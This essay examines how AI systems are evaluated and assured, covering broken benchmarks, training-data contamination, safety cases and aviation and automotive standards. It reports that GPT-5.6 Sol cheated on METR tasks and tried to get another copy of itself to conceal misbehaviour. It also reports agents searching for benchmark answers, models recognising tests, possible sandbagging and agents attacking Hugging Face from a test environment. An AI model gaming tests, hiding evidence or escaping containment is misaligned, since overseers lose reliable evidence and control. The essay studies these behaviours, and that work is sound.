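A score is meaningful only if the test passes good work and fails bad work. OpenAI checked this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that the industry widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed. The model is given a description of the bug and writes its own fix, which is then graded using hidden tests.

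OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

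The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. An apparent limit in the models' ability could therefore have been a limit of the test. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that let wrong solutions through.

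OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, and some task descriptions were vague or misleading.

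The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least a third of the broken ones must have counted as passes. The pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72 to 100 per cent, depending on how many broken tasks the models passed. By comparison, the margin of error from having only 731 tasks is about 3 percentage points.

Faulty tests also distort the other measures in a reliability profile. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. An agent that is rightly confident about a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' predictability scores more than any other part of their profiles.

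Developers can repair a benchmark by auditing it, and models have made this easier because they can inspect thousands of tests and attempted solutions. But the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, and they covered only tasks the filter had picked out. The other 445 tasks may have faults that the filter missed. Outsiders also need to check an audit by a company whose own models compete on the benchmark, which they can do here because the tasks are public.

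### Answers the model has already seen

Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model may pass a test by remembering the answer, like a student who has already seen the exam paper.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could know only from training. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

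Contamination can cancel out the effect of faulty tests, so a model that remembers more of its training data could score higher than one that is better at programming. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks, or 6.2% of a 500-task benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

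The obvious fix is to write fresh tasks and keep them private. OpenAI points to GDPval, where experts in various fields write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check private tasks for faults as they could with SWE-bench. The tasks also stop being fresh if they leak, and testing a commercial model through its provider's servers means sending the tasks to the provider.

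Fresh tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. If a model scores 80 per cent on the old tasks and 65 per cent on the new ones, it could have memorised old answers, or the new tasks could be harder. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by also testing a model trained before either set existed. If that older model's score also falls by 15 points, the new tasks are probably harder. Asking a model to recite answers to the old tasks is less conclusive, since a model that fails may still have learned something useful from them.

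### Scores that depend on how testers treat cheating

A model can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

METR, which evaluates AI models, encountered the problem on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, on one task it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would face, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

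| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these choices is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

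The main way to fix these evaluations is to read transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search transcripts and found agents looking for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. When Princeton's team later checked its runs of the GAIA benchmark, it found three ways for an agent to get at the answers. A file the agent could open contained the correct answer, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. The team closed all three. It also found faults that had lowered agents' scores, including missing software that made them fail every task with a spreadsheet.

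People who review transcripts can count only the cheating they recognise. Suppose a model honestly completes half of its tasks and cheats successfully on another fifth. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the cheating and count it as failure, they will report a success rate of 55 per cent. They can estimate how much they miss by planting known examples of cheating among the transcripts, but new methods of cheating may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

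Cheating in an evaluation is also evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. A company that asks an agent to make a program pass its tests wants a working program, but an agent that exploits tests in an evaluation may exploit the company's tests too. METR noted that the frequency of cheating probably depends on how testers word the instructions, so the rate in an evaluation isn't a direct estimate of the rate in use.

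### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Engineers don't have this problem with a bridge or an ordinary program, though carmakers have sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gives no comparable rate but describes the model's substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment.

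Such rates measure only what a model writes down. It may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave just as it would otherwise. The effect on a result depends on how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of test runs, and never in those it recognises:

| Share of tests recognised | Rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test |
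|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% |
| 90% | 10% |

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, its true rate of bad behaviour is about a quarter higher than the measured rate. This error matters less than many others in testing. If it recognises 90 per cent, the true rate is ten times the measured one. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

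Testers can remove obvious clues, such as the folder names in Princeton's GAIA runs. They can also build tests from real conversations that users have agreed to share, by removing personal details and having the new model write the next reply. These tests look more like ordinary work than invented scenarios do, and are easier to match to what users ask for.

Replaying recorded conversations works less well for agents. A tester who doesn't want an agent to send real payments has to simulate the bank, and the agent may be able to tell from the simulation that it is being tested. The earlier turns also contain another model's replies, which the new model might never have written.

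METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because developers might have trained it to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Monitoring after release

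Even a score obtained honestly on a sound test describes one system at one time. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed. They recommend recording every change and repeating the tests whose results it could affect.

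Users can also change how they use a system. When Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, long conversations could make it hostile or lead it to profess love for a user. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. A test of single questions would not have revealed the problem.

Monitoring can catch such changes if the company checks a random sample of real use and records the total number of uses. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, and people review 500 of them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, reviewers will find about 15 failures a month. The company could raise an alarm when they find 23 or more, which would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of months. If the failure rate doubles, reviewers will find about 30 a month, and the alarm will have about a 92 per cent chance of going off within the first month. By the end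 of that month, users will have had about 3,000 extra failures.

Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be disastrous. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. But a small group produces less evidence about rare failures, and its members may use a model differently from the public.

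How much protection users need also depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. A company that removes the human reviewer should test the system again, even if the model hasn't changed, because the old results applied to the model and the reviewer together.

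Monitoring also misses failures that leave no trace in the record. Someone who follows wrong medical advice may never report back, and an agent may learn to hide its actions from the monitors. METR says checking for hidden actions requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a release. METR's own evaluation of Sol took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this arrangement didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

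## Building a case for trust from partial evidence

No single test, proof or monitoring record justifies much trust in a large language model. Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that uses explicit subclaims to link the evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When that claim is about safety, they usually call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the practice comes from safety-critical industries.

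A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is anything observed, such as a test result or a record of how the developer trained the model, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose a developer argues that a model is good at tax questions because it answered all 300 test questions correctly. A list of customers who got wrong answers would count against the claim itself. Finding that all 300 questions were in the training data would remove the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. A careful author looks for both kinds of defeater and records the ones that remain unanswered.

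### A small case for a model that writes to customers

Air Canada's chatbot once gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, an incident that Pan and colleagues cite, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Suppose another airline wants a model to draft its replies to customers. A separate checker compares any promise in a draft with the fare rules and sends doubtful drafts to a member of staff. The airline's top claim is that, over the next three months, fewer than one reply in 1,000 will promise something the fare rules don't allow. It rests on three subclaims:

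| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 draft in 100 contains a false promise | Staff judged drafts for 300 randomly chosen recent emails and found no false promises |
| The checker misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the drafts that contain one | Staff wrote 29 drafts with false promises, and the checker stopped them all |
| Neither rate will get worse during the three months | The supplier has agreed not to change the model, and staff will review 250 sent replies a week and repeat the tests if the rules or instructions change |

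A false promise reaches a customer only if the model writes one and the checker misses it, so the rate is below 1/100 × 1/10, or 1/1,000. Each test is just large enough for 95 per cent confidence. Confidence in the combined limit is also at least 95 per cent, because a system with a rate of 1/1,000 or more would have to break at least one of the two separate limits, and it would pass the test of that limit at most 5 per cent of the time.

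The third subclaim is included because evidence goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues recommend that a written "reliability case" list the changes that require new evidence.

Testing finished replies directly would have taken about 3,000 judgements, whereas this case took 329. The model produced no false promises in its test, so staff invented 29 to test the checker. The saving therefore depends on the checker catching the model's own false promises as reliably as the invented ones, and they may be harder to catch. For example, the model might apply a fare rule that changed last month, and the checker might be using the same outdated list. If the checker missed half of the model's false promises, the limit on the overall rate would rise to 1/100 × 1/2, or one in 200.

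This defeater remains, and inventing more drafts would do little to resolve it. The weekly reviews will help. After twelve weeks, staff will have read 3,000 real replies, and if none contains a false promise, the airline will have direct evidence for the next three months that doesn't depend on the invented drafts. Until then, it must decide whether it can tolerate one false promise in 200 replies. An airline that can pay the occasional refund might accept that, but a hospital should not accept the same doubt about doses.

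### Trusting the model or its surroundings

The airline relies partly on its model and partly on its checker. Bloomfield and Rushby place such mixtures on a spectrum between two positions. The "trustworthiness" position seeks assurance of the model itself, through careful training, testing and restrictions built into it. The "dependability" position takes little or no credit for the model and relies on simpler, well-understood guards around it. The airline could support the same top claim from either end or from the middle:

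| Credit for the model | Limit on false promises in drafts | Limit on the checker's misses | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit assumed | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 drafts with false promises |
| Some | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 300 ordinary drafts and 29 with false promises |
| Full | 1 in 1,000 | No checker | 3,000 ordinary drafts |

The best argument for guards is that they can be simple enough for conventional assurance to work. Suppose the airline requires a person to approve any refund above 50 euros. A short program in the payment system can enforce this. Engineers can trace every line to a requirement, achieve MC/DC and perhaps prove the program correct. The program still protects the airline if an attacker tricks the model into requesting a payment, or if the supplier replaces the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach with how engineers have long used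 bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

A guard needs a definition of failure that it can apply. No simple rule determines whether a reply will mislead a customer, and an emergency brake on a self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian before it can stop the car. Such guards often need AI themselves, so engineers again rely on the kind of component they could not assure.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and suggest ways to reduce it. A guard can use different sensors or methods from the system it protects, and designers can divide the operating conditions into small sets in which perception is easier to assure. They can also surround an AI-based guard with successively simpler guards, the last of which is conventional software. Another option is to require outputs that are easy to check. The airline could make its model quote the fare rule behind every promise,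 and an ordinary program could confirm that the quotation appears in the current rules. The program would catch invented and outdated rules, but not a real rule applied to the wrong customer.

One reason to seek assurance of the model itself is that guards have limits. A guard protects only against harms that somebody anticipated, and only where it is installed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the incident showed that developers should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) to contain highly capable models. Guards also make a system less useful when they block harmless actions. When a model advises on a difficult question, there may be no checker that is both simpler than the model and good enough to judge the answer.

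Bloomfield and Rushby object that work on trustworthy models often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm a failure could do, and therefore of how much confidence the user needs. The available evidence usually supports only modest claims about how rarely a model fails. For payments and other actions where failure can be defined exactly, a simple guard therefore gives much stronger grounds for trust than any test of a language model. Trust in open-ended advice has to rest mainly on the model, which limits how much can safely depend on that advice.

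### What a second layer adds

Designers often add a second check because the first is imperfect. If each check misses one bad output in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If 10 per cent of the first check's misses also defeat the second, the joint rate is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is a hundred times worse. The second check's average miss rate hardly matters here. Its miss rate on the outputs that have already passed the first check is what determines the result.

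Two checks can miss the same bad outputs even if different teams build them. Suppose 1 per cent of bad outputs are hard to recognise, and each check misses a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each check then misses one bad output in 1,000. If their misses on any given hard output are independent, both checks miss one in 100 of the hard outputs, or one in 10,000 of all bad outputs. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict only one in a million. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect for conventional programs in 1985. The following year, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

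AI checks can have more in common than separately written programs do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their individual failure rates was not a valid way to calculate their joint failure rate. Two models from different companies may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Testers can measure the overlap, but they need many bad outputs to do it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten of the first check's misses also defeat the second, they need 29 such misses, all caught by the second check. If the first check misses one bad output in 1,000, finding 29 misses takes about 29,000 bad outputs. Supporting the full one-in-a-million claim would take about 3 million. Designers who can't run such tests should treat independence as a subclaim that needs its own evidence,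 such as different training data for the two checks or a second check that measures something different.

### What standards ask for instead of structural coverage

Regulators have begun to replace code coverage with requirements about data and conditions of use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks an applicant to define the operating conditions and show that the data represent them. The applicant must also keep test data separate from training data, estimate how well the network will perform on new inputs, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The code that runs the network still has to meet the usual software rules.

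This approach is not yet law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA made its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. EASA updated the concept paper in June, and proposals for particular areas of aviation are to follow. Meanwhile, the agency has worked on individual certification projects, including one for a system that detects other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme said this system might gain approval early in 2026. Safety assessment was to continue after it entered service.

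SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. According to committee members' descriptions of the drafts, it covers a model's development from its requirements and data to its installation, and the first edition applies only to models that stop learning before they enter service.

Carmakers face a similar gap. ISO 26262, their main standard for electronic safety, recommends structural coverage for conventional code. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. Sahu and Carlan write in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024) that under ISO 21448 datasets should approximate the real world, but that the standard gives no practical guidance on collecting them. A newer specification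 on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data, the development process and the system's behaviour in service.

Sahu and Carlan propose a way to build part of that argument. The tester picks a type of defect, such as missing combinations of weather and lighting, and adds test data until a measure of that defect reaches its target. The network should at first do worse on the new data, because a drop means the tester has found difficult cases. The tester then moves on to another type of defect. Networks for recognising stop signs and railway tracks did perform worse on the enlarged test sets. Monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs are meant to handle whatever remains untested. The method makes a test set more demanding, but its definition of adequate data covers only the safety-critical defects that somebody has identified.

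The international ISO/IEC documents on AI are less demanding. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI, describes neuron coverage among other methods but imposes no requirements. Another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology used in safety functions into three groups: technology that can meet existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. A large language model in a safety function would probably belong in the last group. Pan and colleagues describe a draft from the US agency NIST that calls for evaluators to state their objectives, design tests for the context of use, take measurements and then critically examine what the evidence supports.

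Certifiers who work from the newer documents must judge whether the data are representative, since they have no figure like MC/DC to check. That judgment depends on how well somebody has described the conditions of use.

### Safety cases at AI companies

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

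OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to models still in training. It concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

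The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures in OpenAI's guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should correct training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

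The review procedure is more unusual. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

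In November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, its own alignment and the controls built into the product become more important. OpenAI therefore moves between Bloomfield and Rushby's two positions as a model approaches release.

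OpenAI has also found defeaters for some of the subclaims such a case would need, including the subclaim that tests before deployment cover the important failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when employees tried a model designed for long tasks, it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. These changes dealt with the failures that employees saw, but the failures showed that a set of tests OpenAI had been relying on was incomplete.

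Another subclaim might be that a model's written reasoning is useful to monitors because training has never rewarded the model for how that reasoning looks. OpenAI has disclosed that, contrary to its policy, the models that graded some training runs had access to the reasoning. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear reduction in how well monitors worked, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A case that depended on the policy would now have to rely on these analyses, which partly answer the defeater.

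### Whether one number can express confidence

A decision-maker might prefer a single figure, such as 95 per cent confidence that a system is safe enough. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical dangerous model, in which it suggested that a case should ideally put a bound on the probability of a catastrophe. The sketches contain no such figure.

Some parts of a case, such as the airline's two tests, produce numbers, and conservative Bayesian inference can combine test results with a prior belief supported by evidence. Other parts rest on judgement. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the airline's three subclaims. In the worst case their doubts add up, so they can be only 85 per cent sure that all three are true. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent.

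With this arithmetic, a careless author can make a case look stronger by leaving out doubts. An author who identified another 17 assumptions and was 95 per cent sure of each would report 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, even if the system were the same and the analysis better. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found in 2017 that each could give implausible results.

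A confidence figure also doesn't show how high the error rate would be if the claim were false. Suppose the airline is 85 per cent confident that at most one in 1,000 replies contains a false promise. If the rate would otherwise be one in 200, the airline should expect up to 160 false promises in 100,000 replies. If it would otherwise be one in 20, the airline should expect up to 835, even though its confidence in the claim is the same.

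Numbers are still useful, because the author has to define failure to calculate them and others can check the calculation. The airline could report its test results, the limit they support, and the surviving defeater with its estimated effect. A manager would learn more from "below one in 1,000, or perhaps one in 200 if real errors are harder to catch than invented ones" than from "85 per cent confident".

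### Bias, unverifiable subclaims and authorship

People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was already safe and treated the work largely as paperwork.

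OpenAI's dissent reports are a direct response to this kind of bias. They will help only if the dissenters are good at finding errors, which a company could measure by planting mistakes for them to find. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the guidelines but wants members of the technical staff and the board to have vetoes too, so that the decision doesn't depend on one level of management. He also thinks an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a guard stops it. That would help keep a good guard from making a badly behaved model look safe.

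Other subclaims may be impossible to verify. No developer can prove that its list of risks is complete, and thezvi doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In its sketches, Anthropic assumes a model that might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of what it could do. Feakins and colleagues also see significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed assurance methods.

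Outsiders often can't check even ordinary measurements. OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. It would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

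Supporters of safety cases can reply that a test report or a press release has the same gaps without revealing them. An author who writes down "the model is not hiding its abilities" and finds no evidence for it can redesign the system so the case no longer needs that subclaim, for example by denying the model access to anything it could damage. The reply fails if the company goes ahead anyway and treats the unsupported subclaim as a formality.

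The remaining objection is that the developer writes the case and profits if it succeeds. But the developer knows the system best, and aircraft manufacturers likewise prepare most of the evidence for their own products. Certifiers accept this because they can check that evidence themselves.

Companies can separate some of the roles internally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this allocation with good practice in other safety-critical industries. If the person who owns a risk doesn't also provide the assurance, two people have a chance to catch a mistake, though both may answer to the same chief executive.

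Independent review also depends on whether people feel free to disagree. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

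OpenAI denied that its dismissal of three safety researchers was related to raising concerns, and said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements. The company was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.
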